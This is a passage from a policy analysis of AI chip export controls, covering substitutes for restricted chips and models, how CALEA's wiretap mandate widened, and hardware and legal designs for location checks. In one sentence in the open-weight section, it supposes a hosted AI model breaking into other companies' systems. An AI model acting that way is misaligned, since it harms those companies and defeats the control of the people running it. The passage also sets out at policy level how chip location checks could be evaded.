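The effect of switching depends on how many people do it and what it costs them. Let *s* be the share of a mandate's targets who switch, and *l* the share of their capability that they lose by switching. The share of the targets' original capability that is still beyond the mandate's reach is *s* × (1 − *l*), so the mandate keeps this much of its effect:

1 − *s* × (1 − *l*)

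Suppose 80% of the targets switch to a substitute. If the substitute is just as good, as with encryption, *l* is zero and the mandate keeps only 20% of its effect. If it is one-seventh as good, the mandate keeps 89%, because the targets who switch lose most of their capability. If the substitute improves to half as good, the mandate keeps 60%.

The formula wrongly treats all targets as equally dangerous. The value of *l* also depends on the task, since a model that is very poor at advanced research may still write a good phishing email. The formula also leaves out the harm to ordinary users who stay under the mandate and are exposed to any flaws it adds.

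### Rival AI chips

For AI chips, the obvious substitute is Huawei's Ascend line. American rivals such as AMD don't help a buyer who objects to the Chip Security Act, since it would cover their exported data-centre chips as well. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare the two companies' 2026 products and output:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Ascend 950 | B300 |
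| Performance, with Nvidia's 2022 H100 as 1 | About 0.5 | About 3.5 |
| Chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | About 6 million |
| Total computing power produced | About 4% of Nvidia's | 100% |

A determined buyer could make up for the weaker chip by buying seven Ascends for every B300, though the Ascends would use more electricity and be harder to make work together. Huawei makes too few chips for the whole market to do this, because its entire output would replace only about 4% of Nvidia's.

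Hardly any of that output is available abroad. In mid-September 2026, The Straits Times reported in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* that the company was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. Days later, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that it had put its global rollout on hold because it could not meet demand at home. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei had itself admitted that supply was short.

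Other suppliers are even less viable for now. Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, is growing, but the gains Deng (2026) describes in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* are in China's domestic market. CSIS thinks companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit from the Chip Security Act because buyers would see them as politically neutral, but it names no chip from these countries that could replace Nvidia's.

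Inside China, the substitute has already taken over much of the market. Huawei's Eric Xu says that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there, as ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports, though this is the company's own claim, and Beijing helped by discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips. But Chinese users would not smuggle in Nvidia chips on the scale they do if they could easily switch to something as good. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. By comparison, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest, has at most 286 megawatts for AI, according to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

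The usual selection effect is therefore much weaker for chips than for encryption. A Chinese developer who can't get smuggled Nvidia chips loses a lot of computing power, so a location check that worked would hurt the people it was aimed at.

Renting is an easier way around the check. A Chinese company could pay to use American chips in a Malaysian data centre, and those chips would pass every ping because they were where they should be. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that the Commerce Department closed this loophole in November 2026 with a new rule on remote access. The rule will need its own enforcement, since a ping cannot identify a chip's remote user.

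It is uncertain how long the shortage of substitutes will last. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. Huawei's manufacturing partner cannot pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's can, and export controls keep it from buying the machines that would help. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of circuits, but its AI chips won't use this technique until 2030, two years after Nvidia's are due to.

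Rhodium Group is less certain. It projects that if Washington strictly enforced its controls on smuggling, remote access and chip sales, American computing capacity would be 12 times what Chinese firms could use in 2027. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending mainly on how fast China's own chip production grows.

Opponents of chip controls argue that lost American sales speed up that growth by giving Chinese chipmakers customers. This is a reasonable long-term worry, but Huawei's main constraint is manufacturing. It already has more orders than it can fill, so a few extra buyers in Malaysia would do little for it today.

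### The competition clause

The drafters of the Chip Security Act expected that some buyers might switch. The June 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives orders the Secretary of Commerce to assess every year how competitive foreign AI chips are with American ones. The Secretary could also waive any of the Act's requirements, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, but only after finding that:

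- the security mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness;
- applying them is inconsistent with US national security interests;
- the government's other export-control powers have not dealt adequately with problems caused by a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips outside the Act's reach.

Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice in writing, with a detailed quantitative analysis to justify the waiver.

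These conditions are hard to meet. The Secretary must make all three findings, so lost sales alone would not be enough. The third condition also means that the government is supposed to try its other powers, which might include making it harder for rivals to manufacture chips, before it relaxes the mandate. On the 2026 figures, a Secretary would struggle to show a sufficient volume of foreign chips in a market like Malaysia, although the text does not define "sufficient volume".

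The clause may also work too slowly. A company that has rebuilt its data centre and rewritten its software for Huawei's chips is unlikely to switch back just because Commerce issues a waiver. The yearly assessment could give some warning, but the text requires it to cover only how competitive foreign chips are, not whether buyers chose them because of the security mechanism. Commerce would need to know the buyers' reasons to tell whether a waiver would bring them back.

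### Open-weight models

Open-weight models, whose weights are published, are the main substitute for hosted models that a government could order a company to shut down.

Open-weight models are now close behind the leading closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have had stronger unreleased models, so the true gap to the frontier could be larger.

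Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with private questions. This may be because developers train on material resembling the public questions, which would make open models look better than they are.

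A shutdown duty would have little effect on these models, since nobody can recall the published copies. If an American cloud company earned enough from hosting Kimi, an emergency order under the Lieu–Moran bill might stop that service, but customers could move to a smaller host, a foreign one or their own servers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

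A criminal whose account a company has suspended can switch to an open model roughly three to six months behind the best. The shutdown duty therefore controls each new level of capability only until an open model catches up. That delay could still be valuable if defenders use it to fix the flaws that the new model can find.

Law-abiding customers can switch too, but they may have to wait for an equally good substitute. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June 2026, the model had led the public rankings for only a few days, and no open model was as good. A company that lost access then would have had to accept a weaker open model or another supplier's closed one. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index.

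The substitution argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. If a hosted model starts breaking into other companies' systems, shutting it down stops the attack, even if all its customers move to Kimi the next day. Their move would matter only if Kimi behaved the same way.

### Generators that add no watermark

Someone who wants unmarked text has little need for a leading model. Mozilla, which has an interest in the result because it promotes open software, concludes that both open and closed models can handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours. Few student essays or fake reviews take that long, so *l* in the formula is close to zero, as it was for encryption.

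Users can avoid text watermarks without removing anything. The software that picks each word adds the watermark, so anyone who downloads a model's weights can run them with software that doesn't. The largest models need expensive servers, but smaller ones run on a home computer.

Many suitable models are also older than the rules. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists major open-weight releases from February 2023 onwards, two and a half years before China's labelling measures took effect and more than three years before the European ones. New rules can require developers to mark the output of future systems, but they can't change copies people already have. California's law covers only images, audio and video, so a user who wants unmarked text doesn't need to avoid it.

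Most people will probably keep using the chatbot they already have, even if it watermarks its output. A survey could test how many switch to unmarked generators. It should measure how much text and how many images each of these generators produces, rather than just count them as the encryption surveys counted products, because a hundred programs with few users would matter less than one popular website.

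## How narrow mandates widen

When users move to products outside a mandate, the government can extend the mandate to those products. The fifth premise of the exceptional access critique is that governments tend to do this, so a law that won support because it was narrow will not stay narrow. Function creep is the usual term for extending a mechanism to uses, users or systems beyond those that justified it.

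A mandate can widen by covering more systems, collecting more data, serving more purposes or giving more officials access. Each change can come from a new law or from an agency's reinterpretation of an existing one. CALEA is the best test of whether narrow mandates widen because it is more than 30 years old and the FCC, which interprets much of it, has expanded it more than once.

### How CALEA grew

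CALEA's mandate widened first in the data it covered. The law requires carriers to supply "call-identifying information", which it defines as dialling or signalling information that identifies a communication's origin, direction, destination or termination. In 1999 the FCC added six capabilities, and one of the most disputed was a record of the digits dialled after a call connects. If a suspect calls a calling-card service and then dials a second number, police want the second number. But people also type bank account numbers and passwords into telephone menus, and the equipment can't easily separate these from phone numbers.

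Location data caused a similar dispute. Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, had told Congress in 1994 that the call data the bureau wanted would not include a mobile phone's general location. The industry standard nevertheless required carriers to report which antenna a phone was using at the start and end of each call. Privacy groups objected, but the FCC kept the requirement and an appeals court upheld it in 2000. CALEA bars carriers from giving location data to police who have only an order to record dialled numbers. This privacy protection became part of the argument for the requirement, on the reasoning that the exception would be pointless unless location counted as call-identifying information in other cases.

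CALEA next expanded to cover more kinds of systems. In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to apply it to broadband. The Act exempts "information services", and the FCC had already classified cable broadband as one under general telecommunications law. But CALEA's own definition of a carrier includes providers of any switching or transmission service that the FCC finds to be "a replacement for a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service", if covering them is in the public interest.

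In 2005 the FCC decided that broadband met this definition because it had replaced the use of telephone lines to dial into the internet. On this reading, broadband did not need to have replaced most telephone calls. The FCC also covered internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. According to the National Law Review, the "substantial replacement" clause is still the basis for covering both.

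Universities and other groups sued, and in 2006 a federal appeals court upheld the extension by two votes to one. The majority asked whether the FCC's reading was reasonable, as courts then did when a statute was ambiguous. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency would find a similar extension harder to defend in court today.

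Officials could not easily use the replacement clause for messaging and needed a new law, because CALEA's definition of exempt information services includes "electronic messaging services". In 2010 Obama administration officials were preparing a bill to require services such as encrypted email and peer-to-peer calling to be able to carry out wiretaps, and a 2013 plan would have fined companies that failed to comply with wiretap orders. In 2016 Senators Richard Burr and Dianne Feinstein circulated a draft bill that would have required companies to provide readable data under a court order. None of these proposals reached a vote.

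CALEA's successful extensions came through interpretation, while the attempts that needed Congress failed. This only partly supports the critique, because although the FCC could broadly interpret a flexible clause about replacing telephone service, a specific exclusion for messaging has lasted since 1994.

### A security duty that lasted ten months

The FCC's most recent extension of CALEA gave police nothing new. Section 105 of the Act requires carriers to ensure that an interception within their "switching premises" can begin only with lawful authorisation and the involvement of one of their own employees, which was a safeguard against taps the carrier did not know about.

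According to the National Law Review, the FCC had already interpreted section 105 as requiring carriers to avoid the risk of untrusted suppliers using their equipment for illegal surveillance. On 16 January 2025, four days before the change of administration, it went further and used the section as the basis for a general duty to secure networks, which covered how carriers manage their networks as well as the equipment they choose. EPIC's *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025) describes the ruling as an explicit response to the Salt Typhoon intrusions. Because of the 2005 extension, the duty also applied to broadband and internet telephone companies.

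*FCC Expands Scope of CALEA Obligations*, a note on the ruling by the law firm Lerman Senter, points out that CALEA had historically only ensured that carriers could carry out surveillance. FCC chairman Brendan Carr made much the same objection when the commission revoked the ruling in November. TechSpot reports that the vote was 2–1 along party lines. The commission also withdrew a proposal for detailed risk-management rules.

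Many critics of exceptional access would have welcomed the January ruling, since it tried to protect the systems that CALEA had made attractive to spies. It was still function creep by the usual definition, because the FCC was using a wiretap law to regulate network security in general. A mandate can therefore widen whether or not the result is good.

The reversal also shows that reinterpreting a mandate can narrow it as quickly as widen it. A majority of a small commission could remove the duty, and did so before carriers had time to build much to comply with it. The 2005 extension would be much harder to undo in practice, because broadband companies have bought the equipment and police have come to rely on it.

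### Growth clauses in the chip bill

The Chip Security Act has not passed, so any function creep is still hypothetical. Its drafts have mostly become narrower. The original Senate bill of May 2025 would have required the Commerce Department to look for additional mechanisms that could serve "any national security or foreign policy objective" the Secretary considered appropriate, and to mandate any the Secretary found suitable. The June 2026 text from the U.S. House of Representatives drops that open-ended purpose and lets Commerce choose whether to require enhanced mechanisms.

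The June text still lets the mandate grow for several years. Commerce would have to assess possible enhancements within two years of enactment and then annually for three more years. It could require an enhancement up to two years after finishing the relevant assessment. If Congress passed the text in December 2026, the last assessment would be due in December 2031 and the last new requirement could come as late as December 2033. Rehman, who wants faster enforcement, complains that some of the Act's deadlines are longer than Rehman's forecasts for advanced AI. The long schedule also raises a concern about function creep, because officials who had no part in the original bargain would make the later decisions.

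Commerce would also control several of the Act's other boundaries:

| What could widen | Who decides | Limit in the June text |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Commerce, which can add "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" products | Only products designed or marketed for data centres |
| Destinations of concern | Commerce, which can add any country | None |
| Required mechanisms | Commerce, after an assessment | Commerce must give priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks |
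| Information in the register | Commerce, which can demand what it needs to maintain a record of locations and end users | Existing confidentiality rules for export-control information |
| Chips used in the United States | Congress | The requirements apply only to exports and to transfers abroad |

The register is the part that officials are most likely to put to new uses. Commerce would set it up to catch smugglers, but the text does not confine it to that purpose or set a deadline for deleting old entries. Tax authorities, intelligence agencies or officials negotiating a trade dispute could use a list of who owns which chips. The confidentiality rules mainly restrict publication, so they protect companies from their competitors more than from other parts of the government.

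Owners would also find it harder to challenge a wider reading than the universities did in 2006. The June text applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts export-control decisions from most of the law that ordinarily governs court challenges to agency action. Commerce would have to consult the public on its proposed regulations, but a company whose objections it rejected would have few grounds to sue.

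### Not directed, but not forbidden

The Act's main protection against a wider mandate is its list of things it does not direct Commerce to do: require kill switches or geofences, require location checks that need new hardware, or cover chips in the United States.

The list forbids none of these, and its wording matters most for the power to require enhanced mechanisms. That power is optional, so it doesn't direct Commerce to require anything, with or without the clause. Read literally, the clause restrains only the parts of the Act that impose a duty and barely limits the optional power.

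There is a reasonable argument on the other side. If a case reached court, a judge might ask why Congress would mention kill switches at all if Commerce could simply choose to require them. The drafting history would support that argument, since Congress removed a study of ways to modify smuggled chips. But the judge might also compare the clause with CALEA, the 1994 law that "does not authorize" law enforcement agencies to require a particular design. Congress could have used that stronger language again.

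Even if the Chip Security Act firmly banned off-switch requirements, Commerce might still make an off-switch a condition of an export licence. The Act preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers, and Commerce already decides who gets a licence and on what conditions. It is also used to changing export rules without Congress. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a November rule that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries.

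The limit on American chips is the strongest, because the Act's requirements depend on an export or a transfer abroad. Commerce would need a different law to reach a chip that never left the country. The limit on hardware is weaker because it covers only location checks. The Act's definition of a security mechanism includes hardware, and its later assessments must examine ways to prevent tampering. Better tamper resistance may well require new hardware.

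CSIS described an earlier draft as postponing more invasive measures, such as slowing chips or collecting telemetry, until after a feasibility study. That description still fits the structure of the June text, although the text no longer names those measures. Congress would approve a modest first stage and let Commerce investigate the next one.

### Foster's second step

Critics who predict a move from location checks to off-switches can cite Rep. Bill Foster, who has said publicly that he wants both.

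In May 2025 Foster was planning a bill that would give the Commerce Department six months to write rules for tracking exported chips and for stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Foster acknowledged that stopping chips from starting up would be technically harder. The Chip Security Act took up only the tracking.

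Foster has since returned to the second part. Newsroom America reports that in November 2026 he said he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year, requiring licences to operate advanced AI chips. The system would verify a licence before a chip could connect. The licence would then be a legal requirement as well as a technical one, and the system would probably be exceptional access in the full sense.

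Foster announced his plan for off-switches before Congress had mandated location checks, so it is hard to call this unnoticed creep. He would also need a new law to require off-switches, which President Trump could veto. Still, a legislator who supports location checks and opposes off-switches should take the plan seriously, because a location-check law would make an off-switch law easier to enforce.

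### What Nvidia's software collects

A mechanism can also widen without any change in the law. In December 2025 Nvidia was preparing software that customers could install to collect telemetry, the data a machine reports about its own condition, from their AI chips. According to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025), the software would monitor the chips' "health, integrity and inventory" and track their overall computing performance. It would also use communication delays to estimate the chips' location about as precisely as other internet services do.

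Nvidia described this software as an optional service for data centre operators. Less than a year later, it made the software compulsory for specialist AI cloud companies abroad. According to Faisal, Nvidia announced the requirement three days before Senator Scott approved adding the chip bills to the defence package, so the company may have been trying to show that it could police its customers itself.

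Performance data could have uses well beyond maintenance. If 10,000 chips ran at full power for two months, an analyst might infer that their owner was training a large model. The data would not show what the model was for, and a company running a popular chatbot might produce a similar pattern, but officials could use the data to decide where to investigate. Congress dropped the study of workload checks from the Chip Security Act, but commercial telemetry could provide a rough version of the information such checks would produce.

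Several parties could ask for the data. Nvidia can do so through the terms of its contracts. Under the June text, Commerce could require anyone involved in designing or selling a chip to supply what it needs for the register, including "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms". That would clearly cover locations and end users, but it is less clear whether it would cover performance records. American prosecutors could use a subpoena or warrant to seek data on Nvidia's servers. A foreign government could demand data from a data centre on its territory, or forbid the operator to send it abroad. The June text would require Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries with data privacy or localisation laws.

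An owner can limit these demands only if the data stays in the data centre or the software never collects it, because once Nvidia holds the records, the purpose they were collected for offers little protection.

### Whether a vote makes widening legitimate

The best reply to the function-creep premise is that laws should adapt. As telephone calls moved to the internet after 1994, a wiretap law that covered only traditional telephone networks would gradually have become useless. If elected representatives debate a new use and vote for it, critics may dislike the result, but they can hardly say that officials introduced it covertly.

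That is a good answer to the complaint about legitimacy, at least when a mandate widens through new law. A vote produces a public record, gives opponents a chance to organise and lets voters hold someone responsible. The failure of the messaging proposals suggests that the need for a vote is also a real obstacle to widening.

Democratic approval is a weaker defense of widening by interpretation, though such widening can have some democratic basis. Congress wrote the replacement clause into CALEA and presumably expected the FCC to use it. Broadband wiretaps also served the same purpose as telephone wiretaps. The antenna location requirement is harder to defend on this ground, given what Freeh had told Congress. Requiring off-switches under the Chip Security Act would be harder still to defend, because the Act's supporters are telling legislators that it forbids them.

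Legislators also consider some votes more carefully than others. They would vote on the Chip Security Act as part of a defence bill that they are very unlikely to reject, so its passage would be weak evidence of how many of them supported the growth clauses. Emergencies shorten debate even more. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it let police collect internet addressing data under the same easily obtained orders they used for telephone numbers. The law expressly ruled out new technical duties for communications companies, but it made existing surveillance capabilities more useful.

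A vote in Congress also doesn't make a mechanism more secure. An off-switch that Congress approved after a year of hearings would have the same root keys and bugs as one that the Commerce Department required on its own authority. Nor would the vote represent the foreign owners who would live with the result. A Malaysian company deciding in 2027 whether to buy American chips would have to guess what Congress might approve during a crisis in 2030, when the company would already own the chips.

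## Designs that try to answer the critique

A Malaysian company that worries about what Congress might order in 2030 would worry less if its chips could not carry out the order. Designers can limit what a mechanism is able to do, who operates it and who sees the results. The critique's five premises work as a list of requirements for those choices:

| Premise | A measure that responds to it | Cost | What remains unsolved |
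|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | Limit the chip's new program to signing replies, and pay outsiders to attack it before the mandate starts | Testers' fees and some months of delay | Bugs in the servers and relay software |
| Concentrated targets | Let owners keep their own location records and report only failed checks | Slower investigations | The manufacturer still holds the root key behind every chip's identity |
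| Evasion | Use pings to find suspicious sites and surprise inspections to check them | Inspectors' time, and the host country's consent | Smugglers can divert chips before anyone installs them |
| Trust | Publish the design and let foreign buyers test finished chips | Manufacturers must disclose what they now keep secret | Buyers can test only a sample |
| Widening | Ban remote disabling by law and leave the function out of the chip | Officials can't stop a chip they know is stolen | A later law could repeal the ban, and a firmware update could add the function |

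Some of these measures conflict. Inspectors need a register of which chips should be in a building, but that register is a target for thieves.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious design comes from Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned. It is meant for a future in which rival states want to limit dangerous AI development but don't trust one another's word. A neutral inspector could examine everything and reveal only whether each side had complied, but no inspector exists whom all the major powers would trust. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would give that job to hardware:

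1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and its memory inside a secure enclosure, along with a guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through this processor.
2. The parties agree on what the owner must show, such as that no model took more than a certain amount of computation to train.
3. As the chip works, the guarantee processor signs "receipts" that record which data the chip processed and how much computation it used.
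4. The processors in a cluster combine their receipts into one simple claim and leave out the details.
5. An outsider checks the signature on that claim without seeing the model or the data.
6. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the signing key. It can also blow tiny fuses that ruin the chip. Nobody can trigger this circuit remotely.

For example, suppose three devices contribute 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to a model, and the agreed limit is 10<sup>25</sup>. The outsider learns that the total was under the limit, but not that it was 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

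An owner who wants to prove that there was no secret training run has to account for all of the cluster's capacity:

unexplained computation = total capacity − computation shown in receipts.

If the cluster could have performed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a month and the receipts cover 97% of that, up to 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations are unexplained. That is too few to break the limit in one month, but four such months would be enough.

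### Who sets the rules

The same hardware can be fairly harmless or very powerful, depending on its configuration. In a verification-only version, the owner decides whether to send a claim, and the chip works either way. A government could punish an owner who refused, but it could not stop the chip, so this version would not give it exceptional access.

The guarantee processor could instead block any work that broke a set of rules. An owner might accept the rules voluntarily for a fixed period, with no way to withdraw early, in return for a rival doing the same. Alternatively, one or more governments could impose the rules and sign the updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might have to install an update every three months or stop working. This requirement is very close to an operating licence, and if it were law, whoever signed the updates would have exceptional access.

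Requiring several states to sign would make abuse harder. The proposal also includes a "baseline ruleset", a minimum set of uses that the chip would always allow, even if its licence expired. This might cover approved models, or any work on a cluster too small to be dangerous. Gabriel Kulp and others at RAND had earlier described a similar limit on cluster size as a "fixed set". A baseline would protect owners from a total shutdown, but nobody could reliably fix a loophole in it later, because owners who benefited would refuse the update.

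The original idea was more protective, because its rules would have restricted all future rules so that no update could ever make a chip report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this probably can't work in early versions. Engineers would have to define a "backdoor" or "kill switch" precisely enough for permanent firmware to recognise one, and get that firmware right the first time. They now think verification only, with no forced updates, is the best way to preserve the spirit of the idea. This is a significant concession on function creep, because no one can yet guarantee that a programmable enforcement device will stay within its limits.

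### What exists already

Advanced AI chips can already sign statements about themselves and encrypt their work. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra have produced security modules that could be a starting point for the guarantee processor. Researchers have also prototyped a test that hides the questions from the developer and the model from the tester.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) also consider retrofits, firmware changes and a version that uses a server's network controller as the guarantee processor. These designs would be quicker to deploy than new chips, but the 2025 attacks on server processors are a reason to doubt that the designs would withstand a hostile owner.

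The enclosure is the hardest part, since it has to resist states that can spend years attacking it. Engineers also have to track computation across thousands of chips without counting any of it twice. Some claims may be impossible to check automatically, because nobody has a precise definition of a "safe" model. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* puts funding for flexHEGs at about $4 million and reports that in November 2024 developers showed an early prototype that was far from ready for use.

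Even perfect hardware could not detect intentions. A chip that searches a program for security flaws does the same calculations whether its owner wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Owners might also split a large AI system into several smaller models, each below the limit.

RAND's Kulp was also a lead author of *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, writing in a personal capacity. The paper treats chip licensing as an option for cases where the risks justify it or the owner is hard to trust, and warns that careless designs could help governments spy on people and suppress legitimate activity. It also cites an estimate by Lennart Heim and a co-author that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. A mandate could therefore leave almost all electronics alone. But those few chips serve a great many people through hosted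 models, so the number of chips is a poor guide to how many people a fault would affect.

### Lighter options

A location check can reveal less than an ordinary ping does. Petrie and colleagues describe a version in which the chip contacts the landmark, possibly without identifying itself to the landmark's operator, and measures the delay. It then signs a claim such as "this device is in an allowable area", which gives officials only a yes or no. Officials have to trust the chip's firmware and trust that the owner can't slow the clock, because the chip does the timing that the landmark does in an ordinary ping check.

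Owners can also make an ordinary ping less precise by delaying the reply. For a chip 100 km from a landmark, an extra 2 ms widens the circle of possible locations to a radius of 300 km, which may still be small enough to show that the chip is in the permitted region.

A landmark operator would gain much more power if chips needed a reply to keep working. The operator could shut down a particular owner's chips by ignoring their requests. Making requests anonymous or letting chips use landmarks in several countries would make this harder, but an operator could refuse to answer anonymous requests. If a failed check led only to a report, the operator could cause trouble for the owner but couldn't stop the chips.

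Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing in wide use to an owner-run check. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, but that Nvidia supports attestation only on its two newest chip families. Nvidia has not said when foreign cloud companies must start using the tool, what happens to those that refuse, or whether BIS will see the data outside audits, all of which a buyer would want to know before deciding whether to trust it.

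Physical inspections need no new code on the chip. For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the CSET researchers who compared five types of location check. Only physical inspections and pings were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a follow-up.

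Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar sequence, with pings first and then a video or site inspection if something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit, but an owner could stage it or generate it with AI. Outside auditors could do much of the work, though BIS has no system for accrediting them yet.

None of these checks would identify a remote user, and Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without that context. A yes-or-no answer about location protects the owner's privacy well but gives investigators even less information than a full record would.

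### Designs that foreign buyers can audit

Publishing a chip's design lets foreign experts look for hidden functions, but it doesn't prove that the manufactured chip matches the design. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes the difficulty of auditing hardware as the biggest problem for this kind of monitoring. Buyers could take apart a random sample of chips, but this is slow and destroys the ones they examine.

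Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that adapting a commercial design would satisfy suspicious governments. Rival states could instead develop a design together and justify every choice to each other, which would make it harder to slip in a weakness like the one in Dual EC.

If the states can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor. Both would process the same data, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A back door in one processor would be little use without a matching one in the other. But either bloc could lock the device by deliberately making its processor produce a wrong output, so the arrangement protects secrecy and integrity better than availability.

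Aarne and Petrie give the example of security costs rising from 5% to 10% of a chip's price. For 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, that would raise the total from $15 million to $30 million. A government might pay this for a treaty, but the expense would be hard to justify for catching smugglers when pings are much cheaper.

### Legal safeguards

A law can limit things that a circuit can't. The table compares five safeguards with what CALEA and Clipper provided:

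| Safeguard | CALEA | Clipper |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit prohibition | Partial. Police can't use the Act to dictate designs, and it exempts messaging | None in law, only a promise not to propose limits on other encryption |
| Expiry date | None | None for the policy, although police had to erase keys when a warrant ended |
| Independent audit | Of spending and progress, but not routinely of security | Outside reviewers, but the cipher was secret |
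| Public reporting | Carriers did not have to report whether they complied | Users would not learn that an agent had released their key |
| Penalties for misuse | Illegal wiretapping was already a crime | The same, since a technical standard could not create new offences |

A prohibition should bar officials from requiring or using the mechanism to stop, slow or alter a chip, or to read what it computes. It should also cover the department's other export powers. The Chip Security Act's clause on kill switches does neither. The drawback of such a ban is that officials would have to go back to Congress in an emergency, even if they had good reason to want an off-switch.

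An expiry date forces legislators to look at the evidence again. It works best if the register expires too, because otherwise officials would keep the data after losing the power to collect it. Manufacturers may be reluctant to spend money complying with a rule that could end in five years, though a ping check costs little.

Outside testers should attack the chips, servers and reporting procedure before the mandate starts and every year afterwards. A public report should give the number of failed checks, false alarms, inspections and confirmed diversions, and how often other agencies asked for the data. It could give these figures without naming sites.

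Both chip owners and officials should face penalties for abuse. Shao (2026) criticises the Chip Security Act for ambiguous language and weak enforcement, and argues that it might miss its security goals and still harm the American chip industry. An owner who fakes a check should lose access to future chips. An official who uses the register in a trade dispute should also face a penalty, and the foreign company should be able to sue in an American court. Washington would probably resist giving foreign companies that right, but without it they would depend on the government to punish its own staff.

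### A 10,000-chip cluster, designed twice

Suppose a company has 10,000 American AI chips, worth $300 million, in Johor, Malaysia, across the water from Singapore. The US government wants to confirm that they are still there.

In a bad design, every chip must contact a landmark server in Singapore each day and get a reply within 3 ms, or it stops working. The Commerce Department runs the only such server, holds the only key that signs its replies, and stores each chip's location indefinitely. The code is secret, no outsider has tested it, and the law has no expiry date.

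If 1% of checks fail by accident, about 100 chips stop every day. A large training run may need all the chips at once, so even a few failures could interrupt the whole job. If the server is down for a day, the entire cluster stops.

In a better design, the chips run a published program that can only sign replies. Three landmarks with separate operators check each chip every week, and the operators sign the results so that the company can't alter them. The company keeps the measurements and sends Commerce a signed count of chips that passed. The company has three days to repeat any failed check, after which it must report the chip. An accredited auditor can then visit at short notice and also makes one surprise visit a year. The chips keep running throughout. The law bans remote disabling and expires after five years unless Congress renews it.

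With the same 1% error rate, about 100 chips fail the first check each week. If the errors are independent, about one of them also fails the first retest, and a second retest almost always clears it. A broken network link would make thousands of chips fail together, so the auditor would have to find out whether the link was really broken.

The annual visit is there to catch a company that has copied its chips' keys onto cheap computers. The auditor picks 100 chips at random, examines them and has each sign a fresh challenge. If 300 of the 10,000 are missing, the chance of finding at least one gap is

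1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 95%.

If the visit costs $50,000, which is only an assumption, that is less than 0.02% of the value of the chips.

The scores below are rough judgements, from 0 for a design that ignores the problem to 3 for one that solves it:

| Premise | Bad design | Better design |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 0. Untested code can stop every chip | 2. A bug is unlikely to stop a chip, but the servers may have flaws |
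| Concentrated targets | 0. One server and one key control the cluster | 2. No key can stop the chips, but the company's records could leak |
| Evasion | 2. Smuggled chips stop unless someone breaks the firmware | 1. Officials probably learn of a diversion, but the chips keep working |
| Trust | 0. A foreign government can shut the company down | 2. The owner can check the code, but not every chip |
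| Widening | 0. Commerce already has an off-switch and a permanent register | 2. An off-switch needs a new law and new firmware |

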